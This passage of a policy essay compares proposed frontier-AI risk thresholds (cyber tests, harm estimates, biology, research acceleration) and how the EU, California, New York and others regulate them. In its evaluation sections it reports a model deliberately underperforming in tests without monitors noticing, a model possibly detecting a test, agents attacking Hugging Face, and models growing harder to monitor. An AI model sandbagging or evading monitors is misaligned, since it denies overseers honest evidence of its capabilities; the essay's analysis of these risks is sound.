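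The paper gives less attention to a stranger result, which is that a model that never finished the network exercise would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm through a public API. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5 adds $55.9 billion and Mythos Preview $67.9 billion. Most of the harm comes from phishing and similar crimes, which don't require a model to break into anything. The ability that OpenAI's threshold describes, and that the exercise measures, therefore accounts for only about a quarter of Mythos Preview's total. A government that adopted a limit of $1 billion would have to object to models that nobody considers dangerous at hacking, because they would exceed the limit about fifty times over. Either the limit is far too low or the inputs are far too high, and the calculation doesn't help to decide which.

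The total also depends on whether AI makes existing criminals more successful. The formula allows for this, but the calculation applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts that AI makes possible. If existing criminals had the same success rates in the six less sophisticated kinds of crime, the central figure for a public API would rise from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion.

The researchers assume that a model like Mythos Preview adds almost nothing to what the most capable attackers can do. Yet as Jackson and colleagues recount, Anthropic found in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a large espionage campaign. Spying may not show up as a dollar loss, and the $500 billion estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property.

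The order of the rows in the table still seems solid, and it is useful for governments to know that who gets access can matter a hundred times more than which of two leading models they get. But the dollar figure changes so much with each defensible assumption that using it to set a common threshold would mostly give governments new things to argue about.

### What ten attempts can show

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed minimum on the 32-step exercise rather than the dollar figures. They suggest that a developer should have to add safeguards once its model's success rate on the exercise is distinguishable from zero. No model released before 2026 had finished the exercise, so the first success marks a real change, and this threshold is easier to defend than a figure like 5%.

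Models do better on this exercise when they can generate more text while working on it. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every time under a low limit may succeed under a higher one, so the proposal sets the limit at 100 million tokens and also fixes the number of attempts and the software that connects the model to its tools.

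The statistics are less convincing. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that a single lucky run doesn't decide the result. But with the chosen Clopper–Pearson interval, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once, however many times it fails, so the requirement doesn't guard against a lucky run. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would work, but a model would then need three successes in ten attempts. GPT-5.5, which had two, would pass as harmless, and governments would again have to defend a particular percentage.

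Failures are just as hard to interpret, for the same reason that the two imaginary institutes reached opposite verdicts. The paper gives models that failed all ten attempts a success rate below 5%, but even a model that succeeds 26% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of failing all ten. Ten attempts also can't reliably rank two models. GPT-5.5 succeeded twice, which gives a 95% interval for its success rate of about 3% to 56%. Mythos Preview succeeded six times, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88%, but it had succeeded only three times in an earlier round of tests. Running more attempts is an easy fix, and a common rule should specify many more than ten.

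More attempts at the exercise won't close the gap between it and real crime. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the chance of a similar attack succeeding by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, and got 8.4%, compared with 60% from the exercise. They leave this sevenfold difference as an open question. Part of the difference arises because the stage estimates are borrowed figures for ransomware attacks on small firms, while the exercise involves taking over a network.

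Tests also become less useful as models improve or when material about the test problems gets into training data. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a popular set of hacking problems, because the best models already solve about 93% of it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that material about those flaws was in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 flaws that became public more recently. Astra also did well on that version and found two unknown flaws. To compare Astra with other models, an outside institute would have needed the new version and some reason to think it was as hard as the old one.

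The most awkward problem is that a model might do badly on purpose. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra came out, that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had instructed Astra to attempt this, and found in other tests that it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Even so, a threshold that depends on a test is reliable only if the model is trying to do well. A high score still establishes that a model has a capability, but governments would need low scores to clear a model for release, and low scores are becoming weaker evidence that the capability is absent.

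### Networks of probabilities

Jackson and colleagues agree that thresholds should be quantitative but doubt that a capability test alone can supply the number. They suggest using Bayesian networks, which engineers already use for other kinds of risk. These are diagrams in which each point stands for something uncertain, such as whether a model writes convincing phishing messages or whether a company's filters catch them. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a table at each point gives the probability of each outcome given its causes. When new evidence comes in about one point, the rules of probability determine how to update the others.

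A tiny invented network for phishing has only three points: whether the model really helps criminals, what a test of the model finds, and how many phishing campaigns succeed. Suppose that 6% of campaigns succeed if the model helps and 2% if it doesn't. The test comes out positive for 80% of models that help and for 10% of those that don't. One government starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the model helps. After a positive test, that becomes

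$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.77$$

and the expected success rate of campaigns rises from 3.2% to about 5.1%. If the limit is 4%, the model is over it. A second government uses the same network, test and limit, but starts from a 10% chance. It ends up at 47%, with an expected success rate of 3.9%, and clears the model.

So far this is no improvement on the exposure factor, but it becomes one when more evidence arrives. If a different kind of test with the same error rates also comes out positive, the first government's expected success rate is about 5.9% and the second's about 5.5%, and both now object. Evidence can bring governments' estimates together even when they start far apart, as long as the tests are different and the governments agree on how reliable each one is. If both results came from the same flawed test, the estimates would still converge,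 but on a wrong figure.

Jackson and colleagues used phishing as their main case, covering AI-written messages, personal targeting, automation and defences. They chose not to propose a threshold, and offered the method as a way to turn broad worries into things people can measure and monitor. For an international agreement, the method may be most useful for locating disagreements. If two countries publish their networks, each can find the exact probability on which they differ and fund a study of it, though they would still have to choose the limit.

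### Why there is no number for biology

The companies' thresholds for cyber attacks differ, although a reasonable test exists. Their thresholds for biological weapons are more alike but harder to test. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a lower threshold for models that help people with limited skills or resources make or use such weapons, and Anterola and colleagues found the wording close enough to harmonise. But when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote of its own version that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold".

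Anthropic's upper threshold, for weapons worse than anything in past catastrophes, uses the phrase "significant help". The company conceded that many models already gave such help if the phrase was taken at face value, but it thought this reading missed the point of the threshold, which it expected to revise. Its policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold, and instead calls for "a compelling argument" about the risk, whereas the first version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, defined capability levels and the mitigations each required. OpenAI deals with the uncertainty by being cautious. It treated GPT-5 as High for biology while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model belonged in that category.

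The formula for expected harm needs three numbers, and nobody can observe any of them for sophisticated biological attacks. Such attacks are so rare that the yearly number of attempts is close to zero, no one has recorded the success rate of the whole process, and the harm is hypothetical. Several institutions have asked experts to estimate how likely an imaginary group would be to succeed at an imaginary attack, but there is no record of real attacks to check the estimates against. A forecast of phishing losses, by contrast, can be checked against the next year's losses.

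There is also no test like the network exercise. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that the best models haven't already mastered, that several organisations have validated, and that covers the whole path from planning to use, but found none that met all three conditions. One well-regarded test of practical virology knowledge, on which leading models score about 52% and experts about 22%, covers only part of that path.

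Anthropic's trials, in which people worked with a model's help, came nearest to covering all of it. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below Anthropic's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the rise and the dip could both be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that the trial was a test.

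If better data became available, Anterola and colleagues would divide an attack into six stages, estimate the chance of success at each and multiply those chances together. They would count a model's help only at the stages that depend on materials and practical skill, because they think better planning hardly matters while those stages remain so difficult. This is a sensible intuition about absolute numbers, but it doesn't follow from their formula. If a model doubles the chance of getting through the planning stage, it doubles both the chance of the whole attack and the expected harm, however small the other factors are. Whether a rise from one in a million to two in a million is tolerable depends on how many people would die, and leaving it out is a policy decision that governments should make openly.

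### The pace of progress instead of harm

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones, has no precedent and no single route to harm. It could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anterola and colleagues therefore stopped using expected harm as the measure here and looked at speed, which the companies' own thresholds describe.

Anthropic's threshold requires twice the normal rate of progress, measured over a year, with automation as a plausible cause. OpenAI's is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up "for several months". Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating". The first two look very different, but a little arithmetic brings them together. A year at double speed produces 12 months of progress beyond the usual amount. At five times the normal speed, each month produces 4 extra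 months' worth, so it takes 3 months to gain the same 12:

$$(2 - 1) \times 12 = (5 - 1) \times 3$$

The proposed common threshold is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. To measure progress, Anterola and colleagues use an index from Epoch AI, a research group, that combines many benchmarks into one score. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. About 134 days earlier, Opus 4.5 had scored 145, so Anthropic's models were improving by about 44 points a year. The earlier trend, from 2024 to early 2025, was about 16 points a year. Progress was therefore 2.7 times the earlier trend, well below the threshold of five.

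This is the most practical of the paper's three proposals, since anyone with the scores and release dates can calculate the result. It is also very permissive. The two companies' thresholds match only at the exact speeds they mention. A developer that kept up three times the normal pace for a year would gain 24 extra months of progress, twice what either company's threshold requires, without ever triggering the common threshold. Even at the pace of Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have gained its 12 extra months after a little over seven months, also without triggering it. A limit on accumulated extra progress would treat short and long accelerations alike and still be simple to calculate.

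The index can also reveal an acceleration only after the tools that caused it have been in use for some time, because a new model's score reflects research that its developer did before the model existed. A developer could lengthen this delay by holding a model back, since the calculation normally uses public release dates. Faster progress might also come from more chips rather than from automation. Anterola and colleagues reply that sudden progress deserves attention whatever its cause, which is fair, but the threshold then measures the speed of progress rather than automation.

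### Whether rough minimums would be enough

People who want common thresholds can grant most of these problems and still argue that a rough minimum is better than none. Anterola and colleagues use "harmonisation" to mean only a shared minimum and a shared way of measuring it, with any company free to be stricter. They worry about a race to the bottom, in which a developer with vague thresholds pressures more careful rivals to loosen theirs. Even a rough minimum can relieve that pressure, as long as everyone can tell who fails to meet it.

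The April 2026 comparison supports them. If the network exercise had been a shared minimum threshold, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have triggered extra safeguards in the same month. Nobody would have needed to know the cost of cybercrime, or whether either model's true success rate was 20% or 50%.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for "establishing consensus safeguards today" and strengthening them as people learn more. By December 2026 the company had gone further, proposing that developers agree on a series of limits and prove at each one that their safeguards work before going on. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, but left open where the limits should be. Perplexity is easy to compute,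 but it is an even less direct measure of potential harm than a model's skill at breaking into a practice network.

The reply is persuasive for cyber attacks, where a test is easy to run and repeat, and a false alarm only leads a developer to add some extra safeguards. It is weaker for biology, where a floor would have to be based on wording that one of the three companies already considers a poor guide, or on a test that covers only part of the danger. Governments could still agree to treat every leading model as dangerous until its developer shows otherwise, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5. This shared precaution might well be the right one, but it would not set a threshold.

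Even in cyber, a floor only determines who has to add safeguards. The two invented states disagreed about whether the safeguards were good enough, and judging that requires data on how often impostors pass identity checks, how often users get around the filters and how well the developer protects the weights. Anterola and colleagues point out that no existing body can demand this data from every company and penalise those that miss a shared floor.

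Floors also go out of date quickly. The paper sets out two higher steps for when the first step no longer separates one model from another. The lower one is finding unknown flaws without help, and the higher one is breaking into hardened targets from start to finish. AI systems had already reached the lower one when the paper appeared, at least for open-source software, where one project had found 203 confirmed zero-days. Six weeks later OpenAI announced that Astra met its Critical threshold, which describes much the same abilities as the top step. An agreement that fixed only the number would have been out of date before most governments had ratified it, so a useful one would have to specify who replaces the test and how often.

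## Whether different regulatory systems can use the same threshold

The EU, California and New York have set thresholds without waiting for better measurements. All three use the amount of training computation to decide which developers have special duties, but the EU's figure is a tenth of the figure in the two American states. Japan, Canada, Britain and the US federal government have no such figure in law. Whether these systems could share a threshold depends partly on reconciling the figures and partly on what each government wants its rules to achieve.

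### The European Union

The EU regulates AI much as it regulates machinery or toys. Any company selling in the single market has to meet common safety rules, wherever it is based. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, restates the Act's aims of improving the internal market and widening the use of trustworthy AI, with "a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights". The Act is binding and applies directly in France, Germany and Italy, so three of the seven G7 countries already share a legal threshold. They share it through institutions that can overrule a member state.

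The strictest duties for general-purpose models fall on those with "systemic risk". Under the current text, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to have systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities or impact. Kestrel, the imaginary model that broke into a defended network, used 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so it would not be presumed to have systemic risk, but the Commission could still designate it.

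Those duties are to test the model (including by attacking it), to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain. But developers that sign the safety chapter of a July 2025 code of practice promise to define tiers of risk for at least four dangers: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They also promise to decide in advance which tiers are acceptable, and not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

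EU lawmakers set the compute threshold themselves and left the capability and risk thresholds to the companies, but the Commission can challenge the companies' choices. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

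### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and places the most duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, but each company sets its own thresholds, as in the EU. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

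The law's harm definition requires more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and it also depends on what the model did. Expert-level help from the model is enough for CBRN weapons, but in a cyber attack the model has to act without meaningful human oversight. If a gang used a model as an assistant in a cyber attack, directed every step itself and caused $2 billion in damage, the attack would probably fall outside the definition unless the model had also evaded someone's control.

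New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 defined the harm as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act drops the prohibition and uses California's harm definition and compute threshold, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

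### Governments without a figure in law

The US federal government approaches frontier AI mainly as a matter of national security and economic leadership. In early June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) places the order alongside a bipartisan draft bill in the House, but Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law. The order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

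Officials went through the AI model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others at the White House on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described the meeting as an attempt to end confusion about regulation. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported the same day that the White House had no plans to publish the details. Keeping test questions secret can be sensible, but withholding the details also means that companies outside the group can't find out what triggers a review, and other governments can't adopt the threshold because they aren't allowed to read it.

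The companies' side of the American approach is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. It calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists:

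1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The third layer goes beyond SB 53, which doesn't require an outside audit. But auditors check a company against its own controls, and none of the four layers sets a level of capability or expected harm at which the company must stop. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, so they could add such a level. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the pact and called it a stopgap for federal legislation,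 which Trump opposes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted that the text leaves room for future "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the pact only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself.

Japan's main aim is growth. Its 2025 law on promoting AI research and use set up a headquarters led by the prime minister and requires a national plan. Companies should try to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful cases and give advice. The law has no fines and no compute threshold. The Japanese foreign ministry's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* likewise supports an approach that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation".

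Canada came closer to regulating AI with its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have covered "high-impact" systems, but the bill died in January 2025 when the government suspended Parliament. A voluntary code from 2023 remains. Canada has since proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which is more ambitious than its domestic policy.

Britain also puts international agreement first, most recently with its plan for a Manchester Compact. A Labour government promised in 2024 to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law. Its AI Security Institute tests models with developers' consent. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that agreed to ten voluntary "Dumfries House Principles", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles. The Ditchley Foundation,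 a non-profit, drafted the principles, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### Two models, seven sets of rules

To see how these rules fit together, imagine two California companies that each have yearly revenue of $2 billion, have trained one model and sell access to it across the G7. The first company used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train its model, and the second used 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. In tests, people using either model break into defended networks that they couldn't break into without it.

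| Place | Smaller model (3 × 10<sup>25</sup>) | Larger model (2 × 10<sup>26</sup>) |
|---|---|---|
| EU, including France, Germany and Italy | The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | The same duties |
| California | No duty under SB 53 | The developer must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on the model and report critical incidents |
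| New York, from 1 January 2027 | No duty under the RAISE Act | Similar duties to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| US federal government | No statutory duty; possible voluntary review under unpublished criteria; four layers of control if the company joins the accord | The same |
| Japan | No specific trigger; a general duty to try to cooperate with government policy | The same |
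| Canada | No legal trigger; voluntary code | The same |
| Britain | No legal trigger; testing by agreement | The same |

The smaller model triggers frontier AI duties only in the EU, while the larger one also triggers them in California and, from January, in New York. None of these triggers depends on what the models can do, although their capabilities are the reason to worry about the models. Even if an investigator in California proved that the smaller model was better at hacking, that model would still trigger no duties under SB 53 for the investigator to enforce.

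The larger model has the reverse problem. Its developer has to follow California's law, but that law may not count the model's help to human attackers as a catastrophic risk. The developer's published framework could be complete and accurate yet barely mention that help. The EU code, by contrast, requires signatories to set risk tiers for cyber offence, which includes making attacks easier for people.

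Changing the figures in the example changes which requirements apply. California counts computation from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so if the first company spends another 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP improving its model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and SB 53 applies. If the second company had revenue of $100 million instead of $2 billion, it would still have to report incidents and publish basic information about the model, but it would not need a safety framework.

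The penalties differ even more than the triggers. The EU can fine a company with a turnover of €2 billion up to 3% of that, or €60 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about four and a half hours of the same company's turnover. The company may care more about its reputation and the risk of a lawsuit than about the fine.

Ordinary law also applies in every row of the table, and it has no compute threshold, so a court can award damages for harm done by a model of any size. OpenAI faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, and according to Duball the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unauthorised access to computers. But someone must be harmed before anyone can sue for damages, so a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a threshold meant to apply before release.

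### The argument that markets will do it

Many people who have given up on summits expect thresholds to converge anyway. A developer that sells everywhere has to satisfy the strictest large market. Once it has paid to comply, it may as well apply the same standard elsewhere, and its competitors' home governments lose little by adopting that standard too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect", after the way EU rules on chemicals and privacy spread around the world.

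AI companies named EU legislation as an influence in their reports to the OECD. When the AI Act's rules for models became enforceable, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". Company policies were already broadly similar. By METR's count, which Anterola and colleagues cite, nine of twelve contained capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. The EU and California have now made this practice of the largest developers a legal expectation.

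New York is an even better example, because its legislators began with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries and ended with California's "more than 50". This happened without a summit. The state had California's system to copy, companies that wanted one set of rules and a governor who could insist on changes. But the amendments that made the harm definition stricter also weakened the duty attached to it, by removing the prohibition on releasing dangerous models. Pressure for uniform rules therefore doesn't always favour the strictest ones.

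According to Bradford's theory, the strictest rule spreads only if splitting the market costs more than following that rule everywhere. Suppose a safety evaluation costs $20 million. The company has to do it only once for the model, however many countries it sells in, so a European requirement to test protects people in Canada as well. Most documentation also has to be written only once per model.

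Safeguards can be different. Suppose that strict cyber filters annoy legitimate users and cost the company 3% of revenue wherever it turns them on. It earns $2 billion worldwide, $400 million of it in the EU, and maintaining a separate European version costs $10 million a year. In millions of dollars, the two options cost

$$0.03 \times 2{,}000 = 60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.03 \times 400 + 10 = 22$$

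The company saves $38 million by running the filters only in Europe. It would use them everywhere only if a separate version cost more than $48 million a year. Developers have already split the market in cruder ways. For instance, the licences for some of Meta's Llama models withhold rights from people and companies based in the EU.

Market access therefore spreads tests and paperwork well, but it is less reliable at spreading limits on what a model may do for its users. The tests are still valuable, because regulators elsewhere can use a European result if someone shares it with them.

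### Whether Europe's rules will stay strict

The Brussels effect also depends on the EU keeping its rules strict. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus, which delayed most duties for "high-risk" systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in hiring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products like medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

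These changes did not postpone the duties for frontier models. The Omnibus kept the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold and gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The delay matters more as a sign of political pressure. Critics such as Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argue that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. If that view prevails, companies may doubt that it is worth redesigning their products around European rules.

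A bigger change could come without new legislation, because the Commission can amend the compute threshold itself. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, while experts including Yoshua Bengio supported an update for technical reasons. By April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass 10<sup>25</sup> within months, but Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

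If the EU raised its compute threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>, it would match California's and New York's. But models between the old and new thresholds would lose their only automatic trigger anywhere in the G7. The Commission could still designate them based on their capabilities, and that route would become much more important. In February 2026, however, the Commission planned to review the compute threshold that year while giving lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This seems the wrong order if the aim is to catch efficient but dangerous models.

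Whether different regulatory systems can use the same threshold also depends on enforcement. Days before the new powers began, the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) thought it was new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

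By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarised an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. A company that used 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but reported 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> would avoid the presumption, and the Commission would need good evidence to prove the reported figure wrong.

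This is a respectable start for four months of enforcement. Regulators have asked questions that nobody has the right to ask under a G7 declaration. They have not yet shown that a company will change or withhold a model because of a European decision, and the market-access argument depends on companies believing this.

### Whether the state laws will last

California's influence depends on the federal government. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but lawsuits and threats to federal funding can make states more cautious. Congress could override state laws, but Duball described it as at an impasse in September 2026, when Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive".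 Democrats won both chambers in November, so any federal law may now differ from what supporters of an override had in mind.

An override wouldn't necessarily hurt convergence. If Congress replaced the state laws with one compute threshold, one harm definition and a duty to report, foreign governments would have a single American standard to compare with theirs. If it removed the state laws and left only the accord, the United States would have no public legal threshold. The six signatories could keep using the same internal controls, but a company that hadn't signed would have no duty to adopt them. Londoño of the Cato Institute describes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, which fairly describes what would remain.

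The agreement between the two states is also fragile. They match because New York copied California. California's law provides for yearly reviews of its definitions, starting by January 2027, so the match could end as soon as one legislature updates its figures and the other doesn't.

### Models that nobody sells

A regulator cannot use market access as leverage over a model that is never placed on the market. The AI Act covers developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If a model is going to be placed on the market, its developer must also assess its risks during development. But according to a recital, a company's own model doesn't count as placed on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and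 do not affect people's rights.

If the second company uses its larger model to search for better training methods instead of selling it, the EU duties probably no longer apply. California's duties still apply because they begin when a developer trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The company must report critical incidents and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

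No single law is the strictest on every point. The EU has the lower compute threshold, the broader definition of risk and the larger fines, but California's law covers more of what developers do before release. A developer that wanted to meet the stricter rule on each point would have to combine the two, and it has no commercial reason to do that when it has nothing to sell. The argument that developers will follow the strictest rules to keep access to every market is therefore weakest for loss of control, which can happen before release, as it did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

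### Differences that translation can remove

Some of these laws' differences are only in wording. The European term is "serious incident" and the Californian term is "critical safety incident", but a company could write one report that contains everything either authority requires and send it by the earlier deadline. California already allows something similar within the United States. Its emergency office can designate a federal standard for reporting incidents, and a developer that meets that standard doesn't have to report separately to the state.

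Compute thresholds need more care, because regulators can adopt the same number but count computation differently. The EU counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, whereas California's definition doesn't mention it. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP generating data and 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> training on it. If California lowered its threshold to the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> but counted only training, the model would be over the EU threshold, at 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but under California's. Officials could quickly fix this by adopting a shared counting rule.

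Harm definitions are also fairly easy to convert, as long as governments keep figures for single incidents separate from estimates of yearly harm. None of this requires a government to change its mind about AI, so it is suitable work for the OECD, standards bodies and the measurement network.

### Differences of purpose

Translating between regulatory systems does not help when governments agree on the facts but want different things. Suppose three officials agree that the smaller model adds $150 million a year to the cost of cybercrime, saves local companies $400 million a year in programming work, and finds software flaws that an intelligence agency could use.

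The first official regulates product safety and has a limit of $100 million in added harm, so the company must add safeguards before it sells the model. The second is responsible for growth, calculates a net gain of $250 million and wants the model on sale immediately. The third works in national security and wants the government to have the model early and rival states not to have it at all, and would want the same if the added crime came to only $20 million. The three would still disagree if the measurements were more precise, because none of them is mistaken about the model.

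The three purposes roughly match the EU, Japan and the US federal government, though every government has all three to some degree. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argues that pro-innovation regulation builds the trust that innovation needs (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). European states also have intelligence agencies, and they kept military and national security uses out of the AI Act. The Trump administration included biological and chemical risks in the accord with the six companies. Governments differ in how much weight they give each purpose, and a legal threshold expresses that weight as a number.

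Governments with different philosophies could still accept the same upper limit for a harm as large and indiscriminate as an epidemic. No finance ministry or intelligence agency would gain if a terrorist group used a chatbot to help start one, so all three officials would refuse to let a model with that ability be released without safeguards. A model skilled at hacking is much more divisive. A product regulator wants to restrict that skill, but companies use it to find flaws in their own systems and security agencies want it for themselves.

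The only usable test is for cyber attacks, and governments disagree about what its results should lead to. A shared cyber threshold would therefore have to trigger something they can all accept, such as notifying other governments or sharing test results, and leave the decision about release to national law. Governments could agree more easily about biology, but it has no usable test yet. While they wait for a better test, they could at least agree on the harm to prevent.

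## Whether promises made at summits are kept

An agreement on the harm to prevent would begin as a promise, and governments and companies have already made similar promises. In Seoul in May 2024, the companies promised on 21 May to produce thresholds, and the governments did the same a day later. Both set the Paris summit of February 2025 as their target date. Most of the companies published at least part of what they had promised, but the governments have still not published any shared thresholds.

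### What came of the Seoul pledge

The ministers aimed to develop proposals in time for the Paris summit, and the OECD did much of the work that followed. Over the summer of 2024 it ran a public consultation, open until 10 September. In its notice, *Seeking your views public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, the OECD asked how far compute thresholds were appropriate, which other kinds of threshold would be valuable, and what requirements should apply to a system that exceeded one. Between August and October, 166 experts rated their agreement with 98 statements about thresholds. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI and OECD staff presented the first results to an expert group that November, according to the group's summary (OECD (2025)).

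The OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute then held a session on thresholds at a satellite event of the Paris summit. *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, the OECD's page on the session, described a continuing conversation about whether thresholds "could be a useful way to operationalise shared understandings of frontier AI risk". Officials and experts were still discussing whether thresholds were a good idea nine months after ministers in Seoul set out plans to identify them.

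The full results came out in August 2025, six months after the summit, as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Experts generally agreed that several parties should set thresholds and that different purposes should have different kinds. They were divided on the role of compute, how to set each kind of threshold and how many there should be. The researchers thought their findings could inform policy discussions, but that "more research is needed".

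The survey was useful research, and it identified the disagreements more precisely than any declaration had. But it did not fulfil the ministers' promise to work towards proposals, because it was a questionnaire about how to set thresholds and did not propose any.

### Paris and New Delhi

The main text of the Paris summit, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), contains no thresholds and no plan to set any. The signatories noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits, but gave more attention to access to AI, jobs and sustainability. Sixty governments signed, along with the EU and the African Union, according to the Law Gazette, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

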